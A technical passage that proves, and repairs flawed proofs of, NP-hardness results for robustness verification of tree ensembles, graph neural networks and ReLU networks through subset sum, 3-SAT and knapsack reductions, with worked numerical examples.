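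Suppose the stumps for 3 and 5 tested the same feature. Changing that feature enough to flip the stump for 5 would also flip the stump for 3, so the attacker would gain 8 points with a change of just over 4.75 units. The stumps would no longer flip independently, and the changes needed to flip them would no longer add up as the integers do.

The shared budget matters just as much. Under L-infinity, the attacker may move every feature by the full budget at once, so crossing one threshold doesn't leave less budget for crossing another. We can then check each stump separately, which makes the problem easy for these ensembles.

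The scores also have to differ. If every stump scored one point, the attacker would cross the thresholds that require the smallest changes first. Calzavara and colleagues make this observation about ensembles that take a majority vote, in which every tree counts the same. In the reduction, the natural heuristic of ranking stumps by points per unit of change gives little guidance because the ratios are nearly equal. With the offset of 1/4, the stump for 3 yields about 1.09 points per unit and the stump for 7 about 1.04. The attacker must instead find a combination of changes that fits the allowed total, which is the hard part of subset sum when the integers are too large for the dynamic programme.

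### Subset sum in a graph

Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, build a reduction in which the attacker changes the connections between data points and leaves the numbers alone. A graph neural network takes a directed graph with a vector of features at each node. In each layer, it computes a new vector for node $v$ from the node's own vector and those of its incoming neighbours:

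$$h_{\text{new}}(v) = \text{ReLU}\big(C\,h(v) + A \cdot \text{aggr}\{h(u) : u \to v\} + b\big).$$

The aggregation function "aggr" is the sum, the mean or the entrywise maximum. The matrices $C$ and $A$ and the vector $b$ may differ between layers but are the same for all nodes, so one network can process graphs of any size. A node's class is the index of the largest entry in its final vector.

The attacker may insert and delete edges, but only those in a given set of "fragile" edges. A global budget limits the number of changes in the whole graph, and an optional local budget limits the changes at each node. The node features stay fixed. Deletions are enough for the hardness proof. Since the set of fragile edges is part of the instance, the result also applies to verifiers that handle insertions as well. It applies to verifiers with local budgets too, because we can set the local budget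 equal to the global one.

For sum aggregation, the graph is a star. A central node $v$ with value 0 has $m + 1$ incoming neighbours $u_0, u_1, \dots, u_m$. Node $u_i$ holds the integer $s_i$, and $u_0$ holds $-G$. All $m + 1$ edges are fragile, and the attacker may delete at most $m$ of them. Let $\Sigma$ be the sum of the values at the neighbours that remain. The first layer computes $\text{ReLU}(\Sigma)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-\Sigma)$ at $v$. One of them is zero and the other is $|\Sigma|$, so adding them in the second layer gives the final vector

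$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ |\Sigma|\right).$$

All the values are integers, so $|\Sigma|$ is either 0 or at least 1. Node $v$ is in class 1 if $\Sigma = 0$ and in class 2 otherwise, and the constant 1/2 rules out ties.

With the integers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 8, the sum before any attack is 3 + 5 + 7 − 8 = 7, and $v$ is in class 2. Deleting the edge from the node that holds 7 leaves 3 + 5 − 8 = 0 and moves $v$ to class 1. With the target 9, the sum starts at 6, and the closest the attacker can get to zero is 1 (keeping 3, 7 and the target node) or −1 (keeping 3, 5 and the target node).

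To prove the equivalence in general, suppose a subset adds up to $G$. The attacker keeps the edges from that subset and from $u_0$ and deletes the rest, so the remaining values cancel. This takes at most $m - 1$ deletions because the subset is not empty. Conversely, suppose the remaining values add up to zero. At least one edge is left, because the attacker can delete only $m$ of the $m + 1$. If the edge from $u_0$ were missing, the remaining values would all be positive and could not add up to zero. So $-G$ is one of the remaining values, and the others must add up to $G$.

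The budget is $m$ because an attacker with $m+1$ deletions could cut every edge. The empty sum would then put $v$ in class 1 whether or not the subset sum instance has a solution.

Lu and colleagues state the claim as a failure of robustness for class 1, but their argument requires class 2, the class that $v$ should keep. Their definition also requires the unchanged graph to give that class. If all the integers add up to $G$, $v$ is therefore not robust for class 2, because it is in class 1 before any deletion. Since a list of deleted edges is a short certificate for an attack, robustness is coNP-complete. Lu and colleagues state this in the appendix, although they use "NP-complete" in the main text.

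In the stump ensemble, crossing more thresholds can only raise the score, so the model can test only whether the score is at least $G$, and the budget has to supply the upper bound. In the graph network, the two ReLU units detect sums that are too large or too small, so the network itself tests for equality and the budget only excludes the empty neighbourhood.

### Mean and max aggregation

The other two aggregation functions need some changes to the star.

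| Aggregation | Value at the node for $s_i$ | Value at the target node | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $s_i$ | $-G$ | the same for all instances |
| Mean | $(m+1)\,s_i$ | $-(m+1)\,G$ | the same for all instances |
| Max | $s_i$ in coordinate $i$, 0 elsewhere | $G$ in coordinate $m+1$, 0 elsewhere | grows with $m$ |

The mean divides the sum by the number of neighbours, which can make a nonzero sum look small. Suppose we left the values unscaled in the example with target 9. If the attacker keeps 3, 7 and the target node, the sum is 1 and the mean is 1/3. This is below 1/2, so $v$ moves to class 1, although no subset adds up to 9. Multiplying all the values by $m + 1 = 4$ turns the mean into 4/3 and removes the false attack. If the attacker keeps the target node and a set $J$ of integers, the second output is in general

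$$\frac{m+1}{|J|+1}\,\Big|\,G - \sum_{i \in J} s_i\,\Big|.$$

The fraction is at least 1 because $J$ has at most $m$ members, so the output is either 0 or at least 1, as before. If the attacker deletes the edge from the target node, all the remaining values are positive, so their mean is too.

Lu and colleagues scale the node values, which keeps the network the same for every instance. They could instead have kept the original values and lowered the constant 1/2 to $\frac{1}{2(m+1)}$, but this constant is part of the network, so the network would then depend on the number of integers.

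If neighbours with values 3 and 5 both remain, the maximum gives 5 rather than their sum, so the reduction gives each integer its own coordinate. The first layer takes the entrywise maximum, which has $s_i$ in coordinate $i$ if the attacker kept the edge from $u_i$, and 0 if not. The second layer adds up the first $m$ coordinates and uses the same pair of ReLU units to compare the sum with $G$, which is in the last coordinate. The third layer compares the difference with 1/2. The edge from the target node is not fragile in this version, so $G$ is always present and the neighbourhood is never empty.

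The vectors now have $m + 1$ entries, so the network's matrices have to grow with them. This growth is unavoidable on a star. If the width is fixed at $d$, each of the $d$ maxima comes from one of at most $m + 1$ neighbours, so a layer has at most $(m+1)^d$ possible results at $v$, which is polynomial when $d$ is constant. An algorithm could try them all, deleting for each only the neighbours whose values are too large. A hardness proof for a fixed network with max aggregation would need a more complicated graph, and Lu and colleagues do not attempt one.

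### Where the integers are

The stump reduction encodes the integers in the model. Each subset sum instance produces a new ensemble, and the input is the same point $(\zeta, \dots, \zeta)$ for all instances with the same $m$. The result therefore does not show that verification is hard for any one ensemble, and it could not, because verification takes polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed.

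For sum and mean aggregation, the reduction encodes the integers in the graph. The network has two layers, takes one number per node, computes two numbers in each layer, and uses only 0, 1, −1 and 1/2 as weights and constants. Verifying this one network is coNP-complete, so unless P equals NP, no amount of preprocessing of the network can produce a verifier that is fast on every graph.

This is consistent with the earlier result that ReLU networks with few units are easy to verify, because that result assumed that the attacker can vary the inputs continuously. In the graph, an edge is either present or absent, so fixing which units are active still leaves a hard problem, a linear program whose variables must be 0 or 1. If the attacker could keep a fraction of an edge, the target 9 would be easy to reach with the edge from 3 and six sevenths of the edge from 7. The stump ensemble does let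 the attacker vary the inputs continuously, but moving a feature six sevenths of the way to a stump's threshold adds nothing to the score, because the stump contributes only once the feature has crossed it.

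## Encoding 3-SAT in tree ensembles and ReLU networks

Threshold tests also make 3-SAT easy to encode in trees, because a test such as $x_i > 1/2$ turns any real number into a Boolean value. The output of a ReLU unit varies continuously with its input, so a proof for ReLU networks must also handle variables with values between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The original proof by Katz and colleagues made an error at this step.

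Sälzer and Lange illustrate the encoding with a formula $\psi$ that joins three clauses by "and":

$$C_1 = X_0 \vee X_1 \vee X_1, \qquad C_2 = \neg X_0 \vee X_1 \vee \neg X_2, \qquad C_3 = \neg X_1 \vee X_2 \vee X_3.$$

Eight of the sixteen assignments satisfy $\psi$. One is 0, 1, 1, 0, which makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ true and the other two variables false. The assignment 0, 0, 0, 0 violates only the first clause.

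### One tree for each clause

Take a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses. The ensemble has one feature per variable, and we read feature $i$ as "true" if $x_i > 1/2$ and as "false" otherwise. For each clause, we build a tree that tests the clause's variables one after another. The path ends in a leaf with score 1 as soon as a literal is true, and in a leaf with score 0 if all three literals are false. The tree has depth three and four leaves. For the second clause of $\psi$, the inputs that reach the leaf with score 0 are those with $x_0 > 1/2$, $x_1 \leq 1/2$ and $x_2 > 1/2$.

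The total score is the number of true clauses, and the ensemble predicts +1 if the total is at least $m$. Every real input stands for exactly one assignment, so some input reaches $m$ if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula. For $\psi$, the input (0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4) stands for the assignment 0, 1, 1, 0 and scores 3, while the origin scores 2.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, use the same trees but give the leaf for a false clause a score of $-m$ and every other leaf a score of 1. The ensemble predicts +1 if the total is positive. A satisfying assignment scores $m$, and any other assignment scores at most $-m + (m-1) = -1$. Scores of 0 and 1 give the same prediction on every input but require a decision threshold of $m$, whereas these scores keep the threshold at zero, as is usual in boosted ensembles.

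Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input receives a positive total is NP-complete. This problem has no starting input or perturbation budget. They conclude that finding the nearest attack is hard under every distance function, because it includes determining whether an attack exists.

Robustness verification requires an input whose label we know. We use $(1/2, \dots, 1/2)$, where every test fails, so the input represents the assignment that makes all variables false. If this assignment satisfies the formula, the prediction is already +1. To prevent this, we add a stump that scores 1 if a new feature exceeds 1/2, and raise the decision threshold from $m$ to $m + 1$. The prediction at the starting input is then −1 for every formula. With any positive L-infinity budget, the attacker can make each variable true by raising its feature slightly, or leave it false, and can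 also raise the new feature so that the extra stump scores 1. An attack therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

L-infinity verification is easy for the stump ensembles built from subset sum, where no two stumps test the same feature. In the 3-SAT encoding, the trees share features. In $\psi$, raising $x_1$ makes the first two clauses true but removes one way to satisfy the third. The difficulty comes from such conflicts, not from the budget.

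Verification also remains NP-hard when every tree has the same weight, although equal weights make it easy for stump ensembles. Suppose each of the $m + 1$ trees votes +1 or −1 instead of scoring 1 or 0, and add $m$ single-leaf trees that always vote −1. A majority for +1 then requires all $m + 1$ original trees to vote +1. For $\psi$ this takes seven trees, and a satisfying assignment produces four votes for +1 and three for −1.

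### NOT, OR and AND from ReLU units

For ReLU networks, we first assume that the inputs can only be 0 or 1. *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that contains the proof by Katz and colleagues, builds a network from three gadgets:

$$\text{NOT}(a) = 1 - a,$$

$$\text{OR}(a, b, c) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c),$$

$$\text{AND}(y_1, \dots, y_m) = y_1 + \dots + y_m.$$

If all three inputs of the OR gadget are 0, the ReLU unit outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one input is 1, the ReLU's input is at most 0, so it outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. The ReLU therefore caps each clause's contribution at 1. Without the cap, a clause with three true literals would contribute 3 and could make up for two false clauses.

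The AND gadget only adds, so the logical "and" comes from the requirement that the sum equal $m$. For $\psi$ the network computes

$$y = \text{OR}(x_0, x_1, x_1) + \text{OR}(1 - x_0, x_1, 1 - x_2) + \text{OR}(1 - x_1, x_2, x_3).$$

At the input 0, 1, 1, 0, each clause contributes 1, so $y = 3$. At 0, 0, 0, 0, the first clause contributes 0, so $y = 2$.

Some of these gadgets contain units that pass on a weighted sum without applying ReLU. Sälzer and Lange replace each such unit by two ReLU units, using the identity $z = \text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z)$, so the proof also covers networks that apply ReLU in every hidden layer. Bollig illustrates the replacement in his lecture notes. The OR gadget does not need a unit with three inputs either. Sälzer and Lange also write it as

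$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(1 - a - b) - c)\big),$$

in which each unit reads at most two values.

The construction fails when inputs can take values between 0 and 1. If every $x_i$ equals 1/2, every literal, negated or not, also equals 1/2. The three literals in each clause then sum to 3/2, so every OR gadget outputs 1 and $y = m$, even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

Linear inequalities on the inputs cannot exclude this point, because if 0 and 1 both satisfy a linear inequality, so does their midpoint, 1/2. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* changes the problem and proves hardness for a version that admits only inputs that encode an assignment. If the problem admits all real inputs, the network itself has to detect fractional values.

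### The gadget that accepted 2ε

Katz and colleagues restrict each input to [0, 1] and choose a small number $\varepsilon$. They then add to the network, for each input $x$, a gadget that computes

$$\max(0, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \varepsilon),$$

and they require its output to lie in $[0, \varepsilon]$. They claim that this condition holds exactly when $x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or of 1.

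Sälzer and Lange refute the claim with the input $x = 2\varepsilon$. Both terms are then zero, so the output is 0, which lies in the allowed range. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the value 0.2 passes as Boolean. In fact every $x$ in [0, 1] passes, because the gadget's output is largest at 0 and 1, drops to zero in the middle, and never exceeds the upper limit of $\varepsilon$.

At $(1/2, \dots, 1/2)$ every Boolean gadget outputs 0 and every clause outputs 1, so this input meets all the conditions whatever the formula is. The published translation therefore turns every 3-SAT formula, even an unsatisfiable one, into a yes-instance of reachability. A satisfying assignment does give a network input that meets the conditions, but such an input does not guarantee that a satisfying assignment exists.

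Sälzer and Lange find a similar fault in a proof by Ruan and colleagues, which represents truth values by the signs of numbers. The numbers −3 and −1 have the same sign, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which have opposite signs. A network that adds its inputs can therefore produce different results for two numbers that are meant to represent the same truth value.

### Two repairs

One repair keeps the gadget of Katz and colleagues and raises the lower end of the allowed range. If the output has to lie in $[\varepsilon/2, \varepsilon]$, the middle of the interval no longer passes, and $x$ must be within $\delta = \varepsilon/2$ of 0 or 1. The inputs are then only approximately Boolean, so the clauses need some tolerance too. A true clause outputs at least $1 - \delta$, a false clause at most $3\delta$, and the condition on the sum becomes $y \geq m(1 - \delta)$. If one clause is false,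 $y$ is at most $m - 1 + 3\delta$. To keep this below $m(1 - \delta)$, we need

$$\delta < \frac{1}{m + 3}.$$

With 997 clauses, for example, $\delta$ must be below 1/1000. The tolerance shrinks as the formula grows, but writing it takes only about $\log_2 m$ bits, so the translation still runs in polynomial time.

Sälzer and Lange instead make the gadget exact. Their version computes

$$\text{bool}(x) = \max\left(0, \tfrac{1}{2} - x\right) + \max\left(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

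The two maxima add up to the distance between $x$ and 1/2, so $\text{bool}(x) = |x - \frac{1}{2}| - \frac{1}{2}$. This is zero only at 0 and 1, negative between them, and positive outside [0, 1].

| $x$ | Katz and colleagues, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Sälzer and Lange |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
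| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The repaired reduction attaches one such gadget to each input and requires all $n$ gadgets to output 0 and the sum of the clauses to equal $m$. The first condition forces every input to be exactly 0 or 1, even if the inputs are otherwise unrestricted. The OR gadgets then work as intended, and the second condition holds exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. The reduction needs no small constant. Reachability is therefore NP-hard, as Katz and colleagues had claimed. Sälzer and Lange note that Katz and colleagues have since published a slightly different repair.

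### One hidden layer

The repaired network has several layers and $n + 1$ outputs. Sälzer and Lange compress it to one hidden layer and one output. Write $L_j(x)$ for the sum of the three literals of clause $j$, where a variable $X_i$ contributes $x_i$ and a negated variable contributes $1 - x_i$. The network computes

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\text{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - x_i\right) + \text{ReLU}\left(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right] - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{ReLU}\big(1 - L_j(x)\big).$$

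The network has $2n + m$ ReLU units, two for each variable and one for each clause. It needs no separate NOT gadgets because the weights and constants of the clause units encode negation.

Suppose that all inputs lie in [0, 1]. Each variable adds its distance from 1/2 to the first sum. This distance is at most 1/2, so the first sum is at most $n/2$, with equality only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is a penalty that is never negative and is zero only if $L_j(x) \geq 1$ for every clause. Therefore $N(x) \leq n/2$ throughout the box. Equality holds exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause contains a true literal, which means that $x$ is a satisfying assignment.

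At any other Boolean input, each false clause subtracts exactly 1, so the output is $n/2$ minus the number of false clauses. At fractional inputs, the first sum is less than $n/2$. At the point $(1/2, \dots, 1/2)$, which passed every test in the original proof, the penalty and the first sum are both 0, so the output is 0.

For $\psi$ the network has four inputs and eleven hidden units:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{3} \left|x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_0 - 2x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3).$$

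The weight 2 appears because the first clause contains $X_1$ twice.

The restriction to [0, 1] is essential, because an input far outside the box can compensate for fractional inputs elsewhere. Take the eight clauses that contain each of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ once, which cannot all be true, and add a ninth clause $(X_4 \vee X_4 \vee X_4)$. At the point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 5/2), the literals add up to 3/2 in each of the first eight clauses and 15/2 in the ninth, so there are no penalties. The distances from 1/2 are 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the output is 2 = $n/2$.

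Researchers also use these gadgets to test verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) extends them from 3-SAT to arbitrary formulas in clause form and turns formulas of various sizes into 96 benchmark problems. Its networks also have one hidden unit per clause and two per variable, but two outputs. Such benchmarks are convenient because a SAT solver can determine the correct answers from the formulas alone.

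### From reachability to robustness

The results of Katz and colleagues and of Sälzer and Lange concern reachability, in which the instance can place several linear conditions on the outputs. Other papers cite them as results about robustness. For instance, *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) credits Katz and colleagues with proving that robustness verification under L-infinity is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This does not follow from the hardness of reachability alone, because robustness is a special case of reachability, and a special case can be easier than the general problem.

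Sälzer and Lange also prove that reachability remains NP-hard if every ReLU unit reads only one value. Their reduction uses ReLU units only in the Boolean gadgets. Each clause becomes an output that computes $L_j(x)$, and the specification requires each of these outputs to be at least 1 and each Boolean gadget to output 0. Robustness under L-infinity is easy to verify for the same networks. Every output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, and so is the difference between any two outputs. An attacker who wants one class to overtake another can therefore choose the best value of each input separately. Reachability is hard here because the specification imposes many output conditions at once, whereas a comparison between two classes imposes only one.

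The later version of this reduction in Sälzer and Lange requires only that the Boolean gadgets' outputs sum to zero, without restricting the inputs. It fails on the nine-clause formula because at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 5/2) the gadgets output −1/2, −1/2, −1/2 and 3/2, which sum to zero. The theorem still holds because the earlier version checks each gadget separately.

The one-hidden-layer network, on the other hand, converts easily into a robustness instance, because it has one output and we know its maximum.

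- The input is $c = (1/2, \dots, 1/2)$.
- The budget is 1/2, measured in L-infinity.
- The model predicts +1 if $N(x) \geq n/2$ and −1 otherwise.

The budget allows exactly the inputs in $[0, 1]^n$, as the construction requires. The output never exceeds $n/2$ in this box, so the condition $N(x) = n/2$ can be replaced with $N(x) \geq n/2$. At the centre, every clause has $L_j(c) = 3/2$, so $N(c) = 0$ and the prediction is −1 for every formula. An attack is then an input in the box with output $n/2$, that is, a satisfying assignment.

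For $\psi$ the decision threshold is 2.

| Input | Sum of distances from 1/2 | Penalty | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1/2) | 3/2 | 0 | 3/2 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1 |

Only the last input in the table is an attack. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) violates the first clause, and (0, 1, 0, 0) violates the third. The input (0, 1, 1, 1/2) satisfies all three clauses whichever way we round its last coordinate, but the fractional value incurs a penalty of 1/2.

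Deciding whether an attack exists is thus NP-hard for ReLU networks under L-infinity, even with one hidden layer. An attack's activation pattern is a short certificate, so the problem is NP-complete and deciding robustness is coNP-complete. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* proves its own hardness result without going through reachability, but its reduction uses the first two hidden layers only to transform the input variables.

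A small budget does not make the problem easier. To use a budget $k$ instead of 1/2, we replace each $x_i$ in the network by

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{x_i - 1/2}{2k},$$

which stretches the smaller box to the original size. The change affects only the weights and constants of the hidden layer. With $k = 0.01$, for example, the weights grow by a factor of 50.

### Removing the tie

In this instance, an attack can reach the decision threshold but not exceed it. If the model predicted +1 only for $N(x) > n/2$, it would be robust for every formula and the reduction would fail. We could specify the tie rule as part of the problem, but lowering the threshold makes the proof work under either rule.

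Assume that each clause contains three different variables, and suppose that no assignment satisfies the formula. Take any $x$ in the box and round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. Let $D$ be the total distance that the inputs move. The first sum in $N(x)$ is then $n/2 - D$. The rounded assignment violates some clause, so all three of its literals are 0 after rounding. Before rounding they added up to at most $D$, which means that the penalty for this clause is at least $1 - D$. Hence

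$$N(x) \leq \frac{n}{2} - D - (1 - D) = \frac{n}{2} - 1.$$

The maximum is therefore $n/2$ for satisfiable formulas and at most $n/2 - 1$ for unsatisfiable ones. With a threshold of $n/2 - 1/2$, the reduction is correct under either tie rule. The centre still has output 0, which is below the threshold because $n \geq 3$, so it keeps the label −1. Without the assumption about the clauses, a clause could repeat a variable, which would count the same rounding distance more than once and could shrink the margin. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) obtains its margin from a different gadget, with four ReLU units per clause.

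### Which weights suffice

The network in the repaired reduction uses only the weights and constants −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. Sälzer and Lange consider the objection that this combination may be rare in practice. They prove that for any positive rational numbers $c$ and $d$, reachability is NP-hard even if the weights and constants all come from the set $\{-c, 0, d\}$. With $c = d = 1$, this includes networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

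The proof gives up the values 0 and 1 as the representation of "false" and "true", because the available weights may not be able to test for them. Consider instead the function

$$d - c\,\text{ReLU}(-cx) - c\,\text{ReLU}(dx).$$

For $x \le 0$, the gadget's output is $d + c^2 x$, which is zero at $-d/c^2$. For positive $x$, it is $d - cdx$, which is zero at $1/c$. Requiring an output of zero therefore leaves two possible inputs, $1/c$ for "true" and $-d/c^2$ for "false". Each variable also has a second input, which the network uses for negated literals. Another gadget forces this input to be the negative of the first.

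With $c = 2$ and $d = 3$, the gadgets produce the following values.

| | Variable true | Variable false |
|---|---|---|
| First input | 1/2 | −3/4 |
| Second input | −1/2 | 3/4 |
| Signal for the literal $X_i$ | −6 | 0 |
| Signal for the literal $\neg X_i$ | 0 | −6 |

A true literal thus sends the signal $-cd = -6$ and a false one sends 0. If $s$ is the sum of a clause's three signals, the OR gadget for $c \geq 1$ computes

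$$dc^4 - c\,\text{ReLU}(dc^2 + c^2 s) = 48 - 2\,\text{ReLU}(12 + 4s).$$

This is 24 if all the literals are false and 48 if at least one is true. The constants 12 and 48 are not among the allowed values, but passing the constant 3 through two units in a row with weight −2 gives 12, and passing it through four gives 48. For $c < 1$, the term $dc^2$ inside the ReLU would be too large for a single true literal to cancel, so Sälzer and Lange use $dc^4$ instead. The final sum multiplies each clause's output by $d$, so the specification requires a total of $144m$.

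If $c = d$ and the specification may relate several inputs to each other, even the weight 0 is unnecessary. Sälzer and Lange require the two inputs of each variable to add up to zero, so giving both the weight $c$ has the same effect as ignoring them. In later layers they duplicate each unit and give the two copies the weights $c$ and $-c$ wherever the original weight was 0. The duplicates double the values at each of seven layers, so the required total grows by a factor of $2^7 = 128$. Extra inputs with prescribed values cancel the constants that used to be zero. Sälzer and Lange leave open whether one positive and one negative value of different sizes are enough.

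These theorems concern reachability, and the conversion to robustness does not carry over directly. The network for $\{-c, 0, d\}$ has $2n + 1$ outputs, each with its own condition, and the proof places no limits on the inputs. A robustness instance restricts the inputs to a bounded box and compares one class with another. The theorems also describe the class of networks as a whole, so a trained network that uses only these weights may still be easy to verify.

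## Changing the distance measure, and checking a reduction for errors

The subset sum reduction for decision stumps measures the budget in L1. Under some other norms, the same ensembles are easy to verify. Papers that prove hardness for one norm often extend the result to others in a few lines. Calzavara and colleagues do this for p > 1 and for L0, and simple arithmetic shows that both arguments fail. For p > 1 the theorem is still true but needs a different proof, while for L0 it is false unless P equals NP.

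### Two easy norms

For example, an ensemble might have five stumps and three features that all start at 0. Each stump scores 0 until its feature crosses the threshold.

| Feature | Scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 if $x_1 > 1$; −3 if $x_1 > 2$; 4 if $x_1 > 3$ |
| 2 | 1 if $x_2 > 2$ |
| 3 | 5 if $x_3 > 4$ |

The attacker wants to raise the total. With an L-infinity budget of 2.5, each feature can move by up to 2.5, however far the others move. Feature 1 contributes 0, 2 or −1, depending on where it stops, so the attacker stops it between 1 and 2, where it contributes 2. Feature 2 adds 1, and feature 3 cannot reach its threshold. We can therefore find the best total, 3, without comparing combinations of features.

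*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* gives the general algorithm, which groups the stumps by feature, sorts each group's thresholds, finds the best reachable interval for each feature, and adds up the results. For $T$ stumps, this takes on the order of $T \log T$ steps, mostly for sorting.

An L0 budget limits how many features the attacker can change, but not by how much. Each feature therefore has a fixed maximum gain. For feature 1 it is 2 − 3 + 4 = 3, reached beyond the last threshold, and for features 2 and 3 it is 1 and 5. With a budget of 1, the attacker changes feature 3 and gains 5 points. With a budget of 2, the attacker also changes feature 1 and gains 8. Wang and colleagues verify stump ensembles under L0 by sorting the features by maximum gain and taking as many of the largest as the budget allows. In knapsack terms, every item weighs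 1, so taking the most valuable items is optimal.

### Knapsack for every finite p

For a finite $p > 0$, features share the budget and can use different amounts of it. The $p$-th power of the distance is a sum over features:

$$\|\delta\|_p^p = |\delta_1|^p + \dots + |\delta_d|^p.$$

Moving one feature by $w^{1/p}$ therefore adds exactly $w$ to this sum. Wang and colleagues use this to translate 0-1 knapsack into a stump ensemble for any such $p$. (For $p < 1$ the formula does not define a norm, but the reduction does not need one.)

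Suppose there are $T$ items with positive integer weights $w_i$ and values $v_i$, a weight limit $C$ and a value target $D$. Stump $i$ tests feature $i$:

$$g_i(z_i) = \frac{D}{T} \ \text{ if } z_i \leq x_i + w_i^{1/p}, \qquad g_i(z_i) = \frac{D}{T} - v_i \ \text{ if } z_i > x_i + w_i^{1/p}.$$

The ensemble predicts the sign of the total, and the budget is $C^{1/p}$. At the input $x$ the total is $D$, so the prediction is +1. Crossing the thresholds for a set $S$ of items uses about $\sum_{i \in S} w_i$ of $C$ and lowers the total to $D - \sum_{i \in S} v_i$. An attack should therefore exist exactly when some set of items weighs at most $C$ and is worth at least $D$.

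The items whose thresholds an attack crosses do form such a selection. The proof of the other direction, from a selection to an attack, has two gaps. First, it moves each feature in a solution $S$ exactly to its threshold. Because the proof uses a strict test, none of these features crosses, and the total stays at $D$. The paper's general definition of a stump would avoid this problem, since it sends an input equal to the threshold to the right. Second, a selection worth at least $D$ lowers the total to at most 0, whereas the proof defines an attack as an input with a total below 0.

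Both gaps appear in the earlier knapsack example, which has weights 2, 3 and 4, values 3, 4 and 6, a limit of 5 and a target of 7. The first two items solve it. For $p = 2$ and the origin as input, the proposed attack is $(\sqrt{2}, \sqrt{3}, 0)$, which uses the whole budget of $\sqrt{5}$ to reach two thresholds without crossing them. Even if it crossed them, the total would be 7 − 7 = 0.

The construction does work when a solution weighs less than the limit and is worth more than the target. With a limit of 7 and a target of 8, the first and third items weigh 6 and are worth 9, so the attacker can pass both thresholds and make the total negative. Solutions to subset sum instances never have this slack because their weight and value are exactly $G$, so the published construction turns every subset sum instance into a robust ensemble.

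Since weights and values are integers, shifting both limits by 1/2 repairs the proof. We set the budget to $(C + \frac{1}{2})^{1/p}$ and replace the constant $D/T$ in each stump with $(D - \frac{1}{2})/T$. A selection that weighs at most $C$ now leaves some budget to pass the strict tests, while one that weighs at least $C + 1$ still exceeds the budget. The total after crossing is $D - \frac{1}{2} - \sum_{i \in S} v_i$, which is negative exactly when the selection is worth at least $D$. The total is never zero, so the tie rule does not matter.

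### Rounding the roots

The thresholds are still a problem because numbers such as $\sqrt{2}$ have no finite encoding as fractions, and a reduction has to write its output down. We therefore round. Take the origin as the input, and let $\theta_i$ be the rounded threshold for item $i$ and $k$ the rounded budget. The reduction remains correct if the errors in the $p$-th powers add up to less than 1/2:

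$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \left|\theta_i^p - w_i\right| + \left|k^p - \left(C + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right| < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The weight of every selection differs from the exact limit $C + \frac{1}{2}$ by at least 1/2, so errors of this size cannot move a selection to the wrong side of the limit.

In the example, rounding to one decimal place is enough. The thresholds become 1.4, 1.7 and 2, and the budget $\sqrt{5.5}$ becomes 2.3. Their squares are off by 0.04, 0.11, 0 and 0.21, which add up to 0.36. The ensemble starts with a total of 6.5, and the attacker's squared budget is 5.29.

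| Thresholds crossed | Weight | Squared distance is just over | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.96 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.89 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.00 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 4.85 | −0.5 |
| 1, 3 | 6 | 5.96 | −2.5 |
| 2, 3 | 7 | 6.89 | −3.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 8.85 | −6.5 |

Only the fourth row combines a squared distance below 5.29 with a negative total. One such attack is (1.45, 1.75, 0), whose squared distance is about 5.17. If we raise the target to 8, every total rises by 1 and the ensemble is robust, as it should be. Rounding to whole numbers would be too coarse. The thresholds would become 1, 2 and 2, with a budget of 2, so crossing the first two thresholds would take a squared distance above 5 when the squared budget is only 4.

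For any fixed $p$, the reduction's output is polynomial in size. Suppose $p \geq 1$ and we have removed all items heavier than $C$. Rounding a threshold or the budget down to $b$ binary places then changes its $p$-th power by less than $p(C+1)/2^b$. There are $T + 1$ such errors, so $b = \lceil \log_2\big(2p(T+1)(C+1)\big) \rceil$ places are enough. For 100 items, $p = 2$ and a limit near $2^{100}$, this is about 109 places. For $p < 1$, the thresholds have more digits before the point. With $p = 1/2$, an item of weight $w$ needs a threshold of $w^2$, which has about twice as many digits as $w$.

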